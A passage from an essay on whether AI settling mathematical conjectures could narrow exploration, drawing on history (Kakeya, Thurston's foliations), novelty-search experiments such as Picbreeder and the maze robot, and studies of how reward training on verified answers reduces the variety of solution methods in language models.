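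Larry Guth and Nets Katz took the idea back to ordinary space. In 1946 Erdős had asked for the smallest number of different distances between N points in the plane. A square grid has about N/√(log N), and he suspected that no arrangement has far fewer. In 2010 Guth and Katz proved that there are always at least a constant times N/log N. Their proof starts from an idea of György Elekes and Micha Sharir. If the distance from p to q equals that from r to s, a rigid motion of the plane takes p to r and q to s. These motions form a three-dimensional space, in which the motions that take p to r form a line, so each pair of equal distances makes two such lines meet. If there were few distances, very many lines would cross. Guth and Katz ruled this out with polynomials, which they used, among other things, to divide space into cells with roughly equal numbers of points.

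Mathematicians also applied the polynomial method to progressions, the subject of Szemerédi's theorem. *Roth-type theorems in additive combinatorics* (2025) explains how the method bounds the size of sets without three-term progressions in vector spaces over finite fields. In an n-dimensional space over a fixed field with q elements, such a set has at most about cⁿ of the qⁿ points, where c is less than q. Fourier analysis had given much weaker bounds.

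Dvir took the easiest route and it proved fruitful, contrary to the assumption behind the argument for foreclosure. People also kept working on the conjecture in ordinary space after his success. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case with a long argument of a quite different kind, in a 2025 preprint listed in Fraser (2025), *Fourier analytic properties of Kakeya sets in finite fields*. Fraser uses Fourier analysis to study the finite model, seventeen years after Dvir settled Wolff's question about it.

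### Readable proofs and reasons to stay

The length of a proof does not explain these outcomes, because Szemerédi's was long as well. It seems to matter more whether other people could reuse ideas from the proof. Dvir's whole argument is easy to learn, and the regularity lemma is easy to state and use on its own. Discharging has become a standard tool in graph theory, even though few people read the proof that made it famous. Thurston's papers on foliations gave newcomers nothing comparable to start from.

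People also needed a reason to stay. In the fields that flourished, each solved problem was close to a well-known open one, such as a question about the primes, the Kakeya conjecture in ordinary space, Hadwiger's conjecture or the full geometrization conjecture. Thurston had settled the famous questions about foliations almost all at once, and those that remained were less well known. If this reading is right, an AI system that settles one conjecture in a field may do little to reduce exploration there. A system that settles most of a field's known problems in a year, with proofs that are hard to learn from, could have the effect that Thurston had on foliations. His remedy took years of explaining and some restraint about credit, which a company that wants to announce results has little reason to show.

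### A small and selected sample

Four cases are too few to estimate how often fields empty after a success. Researchers left in large numbers in one of them. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from under 1% to about 80%. They are also far from random, since people remember foliations because of Thurston's essay and Szemerédi's theorem because of what followed it.

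The explanation for why people left foliations also rests mainly on Thurston's memory of events some twenty years earlier. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos confirm that the field stagnated, but they quote his essay for the details and give no figures for papers or students. *As Thurston Says* criticises writers who draw general conclusions about mathematics from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, and uses Thurston's essay as its main example. It reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable. The people who left might have given other reasons, such as finding a better subject.

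Different cases would have changed the balance. In the nineteenth century, many mathematicians studied invariants, expressions that stay the same under certain changes of coordinates, as b² − 4ac does for ax² + bxy + cy². They calculated invariants by hand until David Hilbert proved, around 1890, that finitely many of them always generate all the others. In *The Evolution of Mathematical Theories*, a mailing-list post, a mathematician who worked on invariants much later recalls leaving the field because almost nobody was interested in many of its questions. Part of that mathematician's thesis went unpublished for 20 years, until people in computational algebraic geometry wanted the results.

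## Experiments with search algorithms: pursuing a goal against pursuing novelty

A researcher can run a search algorithm 40 times with one reward and 40 times with another, a comparison that is impossible for historical cases such as the 1970s proof of the four-colour theorem. Computer scientists have used such experiments to test whether aiming at a goal is a good way to reach it, and whether it affects the kind of solution found. The results bear on the second premise, that routes differ in their by-products, and on the third, that a goal-directed search takes the route requiring the least effort.

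Most search algorithms need a measure of progress to judge which failed attempts are promising. A goal is deceptive if this measure rewards moves that lead to a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

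Proofs can be deceptive in the same way. Suppose we want to show that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). The usual method is induction, which here means proving that if the statement holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. If we know only that the first n odd numbers add up to some square k², then adding the next one gives k² + 2n + 1, which may not be a square. The proof works if we try to prove the stronger statement that the sum is n², because n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Anyone who measured progress by how little was left to prove would have rejected the stronger statement.

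### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley simulated a robot that has to get from one point in a maze to another within a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four more show roughly where the goal lies. A small neural network turns these readings into one command for turning and one for speed.

An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT searches for a network that succeeds. It starts with 250 very simple networks, tests each one by having it drive the robot, and scores the results. It then makes new networks by altering and combining those with the highest scores. Occasionally it adds a node or a connection, so the networks become more complex over time.

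The experiment compared three scores and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. The first score rewards the robot for ending close to the goal. It is b − d, where d is the remaining distance and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The second score ignores the goal and measures how unusual the robot's end point is:

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k.

Here x is the end point and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest end points of other robots, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that ended somewhere new. In the maze, dist is the square of the ordinary distance. With k = 3, a robot that stops in a crowded corner, at distances of 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. One that stops in an empty corridor, at distances of 10, 12 and 14 units, scores about 147. Robots with high enough scores join the archive,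 so a place loses its novelty once a few robots have ended there. The third score is a random number.

Both mazes have dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the hard maze, the robot also has to pass through areas much further from the goal before reaching it. A run succeeded if one of its first 250,000 trials ended with a robot within five units of the goal.

| Score | Successful runs, medium maze | Successful runs, hard maze |
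|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage in the paper gives 4 successes rather than 3 for closeness to the goal in the hard maze.)

In the hard maze, selecting robots by closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. Robots piled up in the dead ends because leaving one lowered their closeness score at first. Under the novelty score, a robot that ends in a crowded dead end soon scores poorly, while one that ends in an empty corridor scores well even if it is further from the goal.

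The medium maze is more relevant to by-products, because there the goal-directed search always succeeded. It needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search, and its networks were more complicated, with an average of 67 connections instead of 25. Goal-directed search also produced larger networks when Lehman and Stanley evolved them to make a two-legged robot walk. Those networks had 273 connections on average and walked 2.9 metres, while those from novelty search had 88 and walked 4.0 metres. A smaller network isn't necessarily more useful for other tasks, but these results suggest that the reward affects the kind of solution as well as the chance of finding one.

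Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Rewarding novelty alone produced solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions.

### Pictures nobody was aiming for

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman apply the idea to human achievement, which they describe as a search through a space of possibilities. A painter, for example, discovers a masterpiece among all possible images. Their chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less one can learn from measuring the distance to it.

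Much of the inspiration came from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more, and got a new set of altered descendants. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to breed further. Each picture was generated by a small neural network, which took the position of a point (its x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returned a colour. NEAT altered the network from one generation to the next.

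*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) reports that people who set out to breed a picture of a flower or a butterfly usually failed, whereas newcomers without a plan often found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations. One of the best-known pictures, a skull, took 74 generations. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and breeders chose these pictures because they liked them.

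Woolley and Stanley then used six Picbreeder pictures as targets. They kept the same software but replaced the human choices with an automatic score for resemblance to the target. The algorithm reached the simpler pictures only with much larger networks than the originals had, and it never reached the more complex ones.

This comparison is less fair than it looks, because Picbreeder's users produced the skull only once, among thousands of other pictures, and nobody had asked for it. If the website started again, people would probably breed other striking pictures, but not that skull. The experiment shows that undirected search can find good things, but not that it can reliably find a particular one. Finding good things without a target is what matters for by-products, because nobody can specify a concept that doesn't exist yet.

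A mathematician's essay, *Navigating the Tension*, applies the book to proofs. Its main example is the prime number theorem, which approximates the number of primes up to a given large number. The proof relied on complex analysis, which seemed to have little to do with primes. But the example also supports goal-directed work, since Bernhard Riemann brought complex analysis into the subject in an 1859 paper about counting primes. The essay concludes that mathematicians need both goals and exploration.

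The abstract of *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* describes mathematics as a process without a unified fixed goal. Individual mathematicians do have goals, as did some users of Picbreeder, but their goals differ, and one person's result can become another's starting point. On this view, many people and machines can each pursue a conjecture without hindering other discoveries, as long as they don't all work from the same short list of conjectures.

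### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, also used the skull as a target, but with gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. This method calculates how a small change in each connection weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They first rewrote the Picbreeder network as a regular stack of layers that computes exactly the same picture. They then gave a second network of the same design random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull pixel by pixel, which produced a skull that looks identical to the first.

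Each node's activity across the image is itself a picture, so one can see how these networks work inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. A node that computes e^(−x²) can easily produce this symmetry because the function has the same value at x and −x, so one description serves for both halves of the skull. Other nodes correspond to the overall shape or to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network seems to contain no such symmetry until the final layer. It assembles the two halves separately from irregular patches, and they happen to match at the end.

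Changing one weight at a time made the difference between the networks visible in their images. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the picture remains recognisably a skull. In the trained network, such changes distort the picture and almost always break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple, whose stem swings from side to side when a single weight in its Picbreeder network is changed. They call the orderly structure of the Picbreeder networks a unified factored representation and the disorderly structure of the trained networks a fractured entangled representation.

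The proposed explanation is the order of discovery. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before any picture looked like a face, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the skull and never produced symmetry as a separate building block.

However, the target is not the only difference between the two networks. People selected the pictures in one case, and NEAT grows its networks from very small ones, which may favour simple principles. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that gradient descent must produce disorder. They cite the earlier experiment with picture targets, in which NEAT also produced bloated networks, as a sign that the target matters more than the algorithm.

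### What the skulls have to do with proofs

Two proofs of one theorem can differ in much the same way as these two networks. A checker accepts both, and the difference appears only when someone changes the problem. In the chessboard example, enlarging the board corresponds to changing a weight in the network, and only the colouring proof still works afterwards. Kumar and colleagues make a similar comparison with students. Two may both excel in a mathematical olympiad, yet only one may go on to discover anything new.

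One difference between pictures and proofs is that gradient descent can get a picture almost right and then patch it, while a proof with one wrong step proves nothing. Every piece of a patchwork proof has to be correct, so a unifying idea saves more work in a proof than in a picture, though the saving matters less when a computer, rather than a person, is doing the work.

Mathematicians can also understand and reorganise a disorderly proof after finding it. Kumar and colleagues think that people reorganise what they have learned in a similar way, but see no clear equivalent in today's language models. The skull experiment therefore supports the view that different routes to the same result have different by-products, but it can't show whether mathematicians would later make up for a poor route.

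### Is the goal to blame?

Two papers from 2026 suggest that training towards a fixed target can produce order under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. The resulting network was partly orderly, with many symmetrical patterns. They also took ordinary trained networks and repeatedly removed nodes that nearly duplicated others, retraining the network each time. In one case this cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 and left the network visibly more orderly.

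To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard methods of removing weights left none that passed this test, even when they left as many weights as the new method. The new method left some that passed, and more when a better training algorithm fitted the picture. The results also depended on the number of layers, and the best number varied from picture to picture. Order was therefore possible with a fixed target, but only within a narrow range of designs.

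The second paper comes partly from the researchers who raised the alarm, since Lehman and Stanley are among its authors. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, reproduced the disorderly butterfly and then added a second reward. In one version, a small helper network compresses each node's pattern to two numbers and tries to rebuild it. The main network minimises

picture error + λ × rebuilding error,

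where λ sets how much the second term counts. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so the main network has a reason to produce them. The successful runs were clearly more symmetrical, although they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and the method did not work every time.

Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on arithmetic. They trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97, where only remainders on division by 97 matter, and tested it on the other half. The network typically needed 98,000 steps to get 99% of the unseen problems right with a standard training method, and 8,000 with the best version of the extra reward. Better structure may explain this, but helper networks with random, fixed weights also sped up learning in two of the four set-ups, so part of the gain may come from compression alone.

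If this carries over to mathematics, a developer may be able to get fruitful proofs without giving up goals. It might be enough to reward a second quality alongside correctness, such as how easily a proof adapts to related statements, though choosing that quality would be the hard part.

A third paper, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models instead of people as its users. Although the models had no set target, they kept returning to favourite pictures and published dozens of near-copies. On a measure of visual variety across 2,000 pictures, their output scored 0.614, barely above random choices (0.612) and well below the human archive (0.681). Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but 10–20% of the pictures were then noisy patterns with nothing recognisable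 in them.

The main runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a leading model, though the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse. Picbreeder's success seems to have depended on the varied tastes of its users as well as on the lack of a common goal. A mathematical community that relied on copies of one model to explore could lose that variety even if nobody gave the model a conjecture to settle.

### Keeping the best of each kind

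An algorithm can also search for the best solution of each kind, instead of pursuing only a goal or only novelty. Mouret and Clune introduced a simple method for this, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few features in which solutions can differ and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. It picks a stored solution at random and alters it slightly.
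2. It measures how good the new solution is and which features it has.
3. It finds the cell of the grid that matches those features.
4. It stores the new solution there if the cell is empty or holds a worse one.

A solution competes only with others of its own kind. For the chessboard problem, one cell might hold the shortest proof that lists arrangements and another the shortest proof that counts colours. A shorter proof by listing would replace the old one but leave the colouring proof in place. The search also wouldn't stop at the first valid proof, because other cells would still be empty. Stored solutions of one kind can be starting points for another, much as the dish was for the skull.

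Keeping this variety can also help with the original goal. Earle and colleagues note that earlier attempts to evolve known Picbreeder images failed when the algorithm pursued only resemblance to the target, and that methods that keep variety did better. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving computer programs, uses a related archive.

Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the method has to evaluate very many candidates, and suggests a way to reduce that number. The best solutions of different kinds often have much in common and may lie close together in the space of underlying designs, so finding some of them makes it easier to find others. If that were true of proofs, a machine's first proof could help people find the approaches it had skipped.

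### Where the search for novelty breaks down

Novelty search does badly when it is easy to do something new and useless. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could wander into unlimited empty space. Each new spot there counted as novel, and only 5 of 100 novelty search runs reached the goal. Goal-directed search reached it in 2 of 100 runs.

Mathematics is more like the open maze than the closed one, because a program can produce new true statements forever by adding pairs of large numbers that nobody has added before. Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimum standard that every solution must meet before its novelty counts. In mathematics, such a standard might require a new statement to shorten the proofs of several known ones.

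But novelty search can still work in a large space. In another test, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path, or 400 numbers, instead of by its end point alone. Novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They think this is because NEAT tries simple networks first, and simple networks rarely produce chaotic paths.

The measure of difference is harder to get right. It can be coarse, but it must capture the important differences. When the experimenters recorded only which square of a 4 × 4 grid the robot ended in, the search needed about three times as many trials but still succeeded. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, success fell to 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places then looked the same.

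There is no agreed measure of how different two proofs are. Counting shared words or proof steps would treat the same idea in two notations as two discoveries. Hadari and Koberda describe this as the translation problem. MAP-Elites has a similar weakness, because someone has to choose the features. If nobody has thought of colouring as a feature, a colouring proof may land in the same cell as another short proof and be replaced by it.

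Critics can also object that mazes, walking robots and small pictures are toy problems, and that Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive. These objections are weaker for the walking task, a standard problem in robotics, and other groups have found novelty useful for evolving networks that learn. Still, none of these tasks comes close to a research problem in mathematics. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective.

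### When the checker gives only yes or no

A proof checker cannot mislead a search the way distance misled the robots, because an attempt scores no higher for being close to a proof. But if every failed attempt scores zero, an evolutionary algorithm has to choose among the failures at random. With random scores, the search in the maze experiment solved the medium maze in about half of the runs and the hard maze in a tenth.

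AI systems do much better than this because they don't start from random attempts. A language model has learned from human proofs which steps are plausible, and training on verified answers makes it more likely to repeat steps that led to success. Many systems also estimate how promising an unfinished proof is. This reintroduces a measure of progress, which can be deceptive. For example, an estimate based on how much remains to be proved would rate the stronger statement about odd numbers as less promising.

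The checker is more useful for collecting by-products, because it can certify each auxiliary result whether or not the main proof succeeds. A system could therefore keep an archive of proved results, sorted by the ideas they use. In the maze, every robot that ended somewhere new had solved the problem of getting there, even though nobody had set that problem. Lehman and Stanley admit that most such robots would not impress anyone, and an archive of proved results would have the same problem until someone worked out which were worth keeping.

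## Experiments with language models: whether reward for correct answers narrows the methods tried

A language model starts with some of the variety of the human proofs it has learned from, and training on verified answers may reduce that variety. In this training, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a checker marks each final answer or whole proof right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce right ones more often. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI theorem proving, lists DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Leanabell-Prover among the systems trained on a proof checker's verdicts. The verdict doesn't depend on the method used, but if training still favours the method the model already uses most, the third premise holds within the system, and all its searches will tend towards that method.

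### Why the common method grows faster

Suppose that a model working on one problem uses a common correct method with probability 0.50, uses a rare correct method with probability 0.05, and makes an error with probability 0.45. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and an error earns 0, so the expected reward J is 0.55. The model gives each option a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^z. The policy gradient is the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. It changes each score in proportion to

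p(r − J),

where p is the option's probability and r its reward. The common method's score rises by 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, the rare method's by 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225, and the score for errors falls by 0.2475. Both methods earn the full reward, but the common one gains ten times as much because the model produces it ten times as often. After one step of this size the common method has a probability of 61%, while the rare one is still at about 5%.

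If training continues in very small steps, the gap keeps widening:

| Correct solutions | Common method | Rare method | Ratio | Chance that two correct solutions use different methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (start) | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 | 17% |
| 90% | 87% | 3.4% | 25 to 1 | 7% |
| 99% | 98% | 1.2% | 82 to 1 | 2% |

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, show where this leads. If one correct method starts ahead of all the others, its share of the correct solutions tends to 100%. A method that has become rare is also hard to recover, because training can reinforce only what the model produces. At a probability of 0.1%, a method turns up in fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts. This analysis gives every method its own independent score. In a real network the methods share connections, so training on one can also strengthen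 or weaken another.

The reward itself doesn't favour the common method, because any mixture of the two methods earns the same once the model is always right. The result also changes if the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Under the best possible policy, each probability is then its starting value times e^(r/β), where r is the reward, rescaled so that the total is 1. Both correct methods get the same factor, so their ratio stays at 10 to 1. With β = 0.5, the common method ends at 82%, errors at 10% and the rare method at 8%, which is higher than the rare method's starting share.

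This protection fails if one method works more reliably than the other. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration when the difference in reward is large compared with β. Suppose that one method leads to a correct solution 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and that these rates are fixed. The best policy then multiplies the odds in favour of the first method by e^(0.3/β). This factor is only 1.8 at β = 0.5, but more than three million at β = 0.02, and developers use penalties that weak. Theory therefore suggests that training will favour the easy route, both because the model used it more often at the start and because it works more reliably.

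### What many attempts reveal

Researchers usually test for lost variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model might solve one problem in half of its attempts and another, which needs an unusual method, in 2% of them. Training might raise the first rate to 90% and lower the second to zero. Average success on a single attempt would rise from 26% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one.

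In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained with rewards for correct answers to their base models, the versions before this training. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B on six sets of mathematical problems, and other models on programming and on problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

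They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others at several stages:

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss came afterwards.

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. On a 2024 American competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. When the trained model's output was made as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems. By contrast, training a model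 on solutions written by a stronger one extended the range of problems it could solve.

### Longer training

*Scaling Up RL* (July 2025) gives a more optimistic account of what training can add. The researchers trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for a long time on varied tasks, and periodically reset the reference model used to calculate the distance penalty. Performance rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains don't contradict Yue and colleagues, who also found large gains in average performance. The large gain on logic puzzles suggests that the model learned something new, but an average score isn't enough to establish that.

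In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues provided direct evidence in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They followed individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. But it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell. Yue and colleagues' totals are therefore compatible with real gains on some problems.

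Chen and colleagues blame the loss on training that continues after it has stopped being useful. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, and that is its true rate, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't noticeably improve the chance of success within 256 attempts (pass@256), but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the single-attempt success rate on two harder problem sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In another run, they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, so training could only make the failed attempts less likely. Pass@256 on difficult problems then rose above the base model's level. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily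 on how developers choose problems and when they stop training.

### Formal proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, looked for the same effect in Lean, where a wrong argument can't pass by luck. They took DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that had already learned to write Lean proofs from examples, and trained it on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, the trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with hundreds.

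They then ranked the correct proofs of each training theorem by how likely the original model was to write them. Training often raised the probability of the most likely proofs but hardly ever raised that of the rarest. The worked example shows the same pattern, although in this experiment a "rare" proof may be an ordinary argument in unusual wording.

The proposed remedy gives likely proofs a smaller reward. The most likely of 32 attempts receives 0.75 if it is correct, while the least likely receives almost 1 if it is correct. During one pass through the training theorems, the original model proved 7,707, a model with standard training proved 7,860, and the best version with the new reward proved 8,065. That version also had a stronger penalty for diverging from the original model and took two training steps on each batch. The stronger penalty alone stopped the decline in performance at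 large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement.

However, standard training doesn't always leave a model worse than it was before. In a larger comparison by the same researchers, DeepSeek's own trained model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, proved 87.5% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts. The model before that training proved 83.1%, and the one trained with the new reward proved 88.8%.

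In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (January 2026), Burton tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on a standard set of 244 theorems. The model proved 38 within 16 attempts, 42 within 32 and still 42 within 64. When Burton made the attempts begin with different standard proof steps, the totals rose to 55, 58 and 60. Rewording the instruction instead left the total for 16 attempts at 38.

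These figures are weak evidence. Burton's model proved 17% of the theorems within 32 attempts, but He and colleagues measured 49% for the same model on the same test. Something in Burton's set-up probably held the model back, and the prescribed openings may have worked around that problem. Of the net gain of 17 theorems at 16 attempts, 15 were theorems that other provers routinely prove without help. Burton attributes the narrowing to reinforcement learning because the base model proved nothing. But the base model had not been trained on examples of proofs either, and He and colleagues found that the version with that training already proved 47%.

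Prescribing an opening is still reasonable if training mainly narrows the choice of first step. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (August 2026) tests this on two trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B using Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers to reach a target. It groups all possible solutions by their first operation, which separates a model that never starts on a group from one that starts but fails to finish. As its title suggests, it finds that the difficulty is mainly in starting, and that the models can still finish solutions from openings they don't choose themselves.

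### Counting the methods

A model can lose methods without its pass@k falling, as long as one reliable method remains for each problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore built ModeBench, a set of five tasks whose checkers test whether a solution is correct and identify which solution it is. Different solutions are different valid answers in graph colouring and meal planning, and different ways to reach the same answer in Countdown and algebra. The fifth task is writing short Python programs. The main measure is the chance that two correct solutions to the same problem differ, as in the last column of the first table.

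For Qwen2.5-3B, training reduced this chance in 14 of 15 comparisons across the five tasks and three training algorithms. The model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

The study, dated October 2026, also covers seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On the harder graph problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a correct colouring in all 1,024 attempts, yet 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. The figure would be about 19% if every valid colouring were equally likely. This repetition does no harm when one colouring is enough. On Python problems with several hundred known solutions on average, even 512 attempts produced only one to four different solutions. But ModeBench has no results for these seven models before training, so it can't show how much of the repetition comes from training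 on verified answers.

Two studies from May 2026 are closer to mathematical practice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted published human solutions to 80 American competition problems into 217 strategies. They asked four models to solve each problem in several ways, and got 184 valid strategies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 152 from DeepSeek-V3.2, 151 from GPT-5.4 and 110 from Claude Opus 4.6. Together, the models found 50 strategies that were not in the human collection. On 20 of the problems, the best model found 39 of the 55 human strategies after three runs. The comparison favours the humans because it compares the pooled ideas of many people with those of one model at a time.

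In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, later including GPT-5.6 Sol, on problems for which people had found at least three methods. In four attempts at a problem, the models used 1.78 methods on average. Asking for several methods at once raised this to 2.39 but lowered accuracy by a median of 11 percentage points. About 24% of the models' correct solutions used a method not found among the human solutions, and 31% of the human solutions used a method that no model had tried.

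All these counts depend on what makes two methods different. Petrov and colleagues used a language model to judge this, while Yang and colleagues used two models and had people settle the disagreements. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, compared 19 ways to measure the distance between proofs and found that they can contradict each other. Nikolaou also examined two proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof multiplies the primes on any finite list and adds 1. No prime on the list divides the result, so its smallest prime factor is missing from the list. For the list 3, 5 the result is 16, and the missing prime is 2. Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof uses topology and looks quite unlike Euclid's, but when Nikolaou ran formal versions of both proofs as programs, they returned the same missing prime for every list.

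A measure that compares the results the proofs depend on puts Euclid's proof far from Furstenberg's, which agrees with most people's intuition. This measure is probably more relevant to by-products, because a topological argument can suggest topological questions regardless of the number it computes. Lean itself does not provide such a measure, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical.

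### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to keep rare methods in the training material. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution when it first appears, then keep training on all the stored examples equally. This resembles the archive in novelty search, except that every entry must be correct. In the worked example, with both methods stored, the extra training changes each method's score in proportion to ½ − p, so the common method gains nothing and the rare one gains 0.45.

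On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best version of this remedy raised the chance of success within eight attempts by 90% compared with a standard algorithm, and gave the equivalent of 1.9 times as many different solutions. The researchers also changed the tasks, for instance by removing a colour, and checked whether any of four earlier correct answers still worked. The version of the remedy built on the standard algorithm raised the chance that one did by almost 20 percentage points in graph colouring, but by only 0.1 points in algebra. A method is more fruitful if it can cope with a changed problem, so the result for algebra, the task most like a proof, is disappointing.

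Huang and colleagues have another model suggest several methods for each training problem, then stop any one method from dominating. In October 2026 they reported gains of up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models over other training methods. They also found that accuracy can suddenly collapse late in standard training, which they attribute to the loss of alternative methods. If that explanation is right, developers have a reason to preserve a variety of methods even if they don't care about mathematical by-products.

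It is harder to tell whether a remedy preserves ideas or only wording. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports a test of He and colleagues' reward on a small Qwen2.5 model. On one set of problems, the model trained with this reward scored higher than one given standard training for diversity of equations (0.35 against 0.32), but lower for diversity of wording (0.26 against 0.36). The base model scored higher than both on each measure.

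A cheaper option is to use more than one model. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models settle on different answers, so two together cover more solutions than either alone. This helps mathematics as a whole only if the leading systems remain different.

### Many attempts, one accepted proof

A company working on a famous conjecture can make far more attempts than any of these experiments allowed. Nikolaou notes OpenAI's announcement in September that about 10,000 agents had worked on a problem about the flow of fluids. In the worked example, the rare method still has a probability of 1.2% when the model is right 99% of the time, so it would turn up about 120 times in 10,000 independent attempts. A search that large would probably miss a method only if training had made it much rarer than that, which the Python results suggest can happen.

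Extra attempts preserve variety only if the company keeps searching after the first correct proof and stores the proofs that differ from it. If the search stops at the first correct proof, the chance that this proof uses the rare method equals that method's share of correct solutions, however many attempts the company allows. That share is 9% before training, 4% when the model is right 90% of the time, and 1% when it is right 99% of the time.

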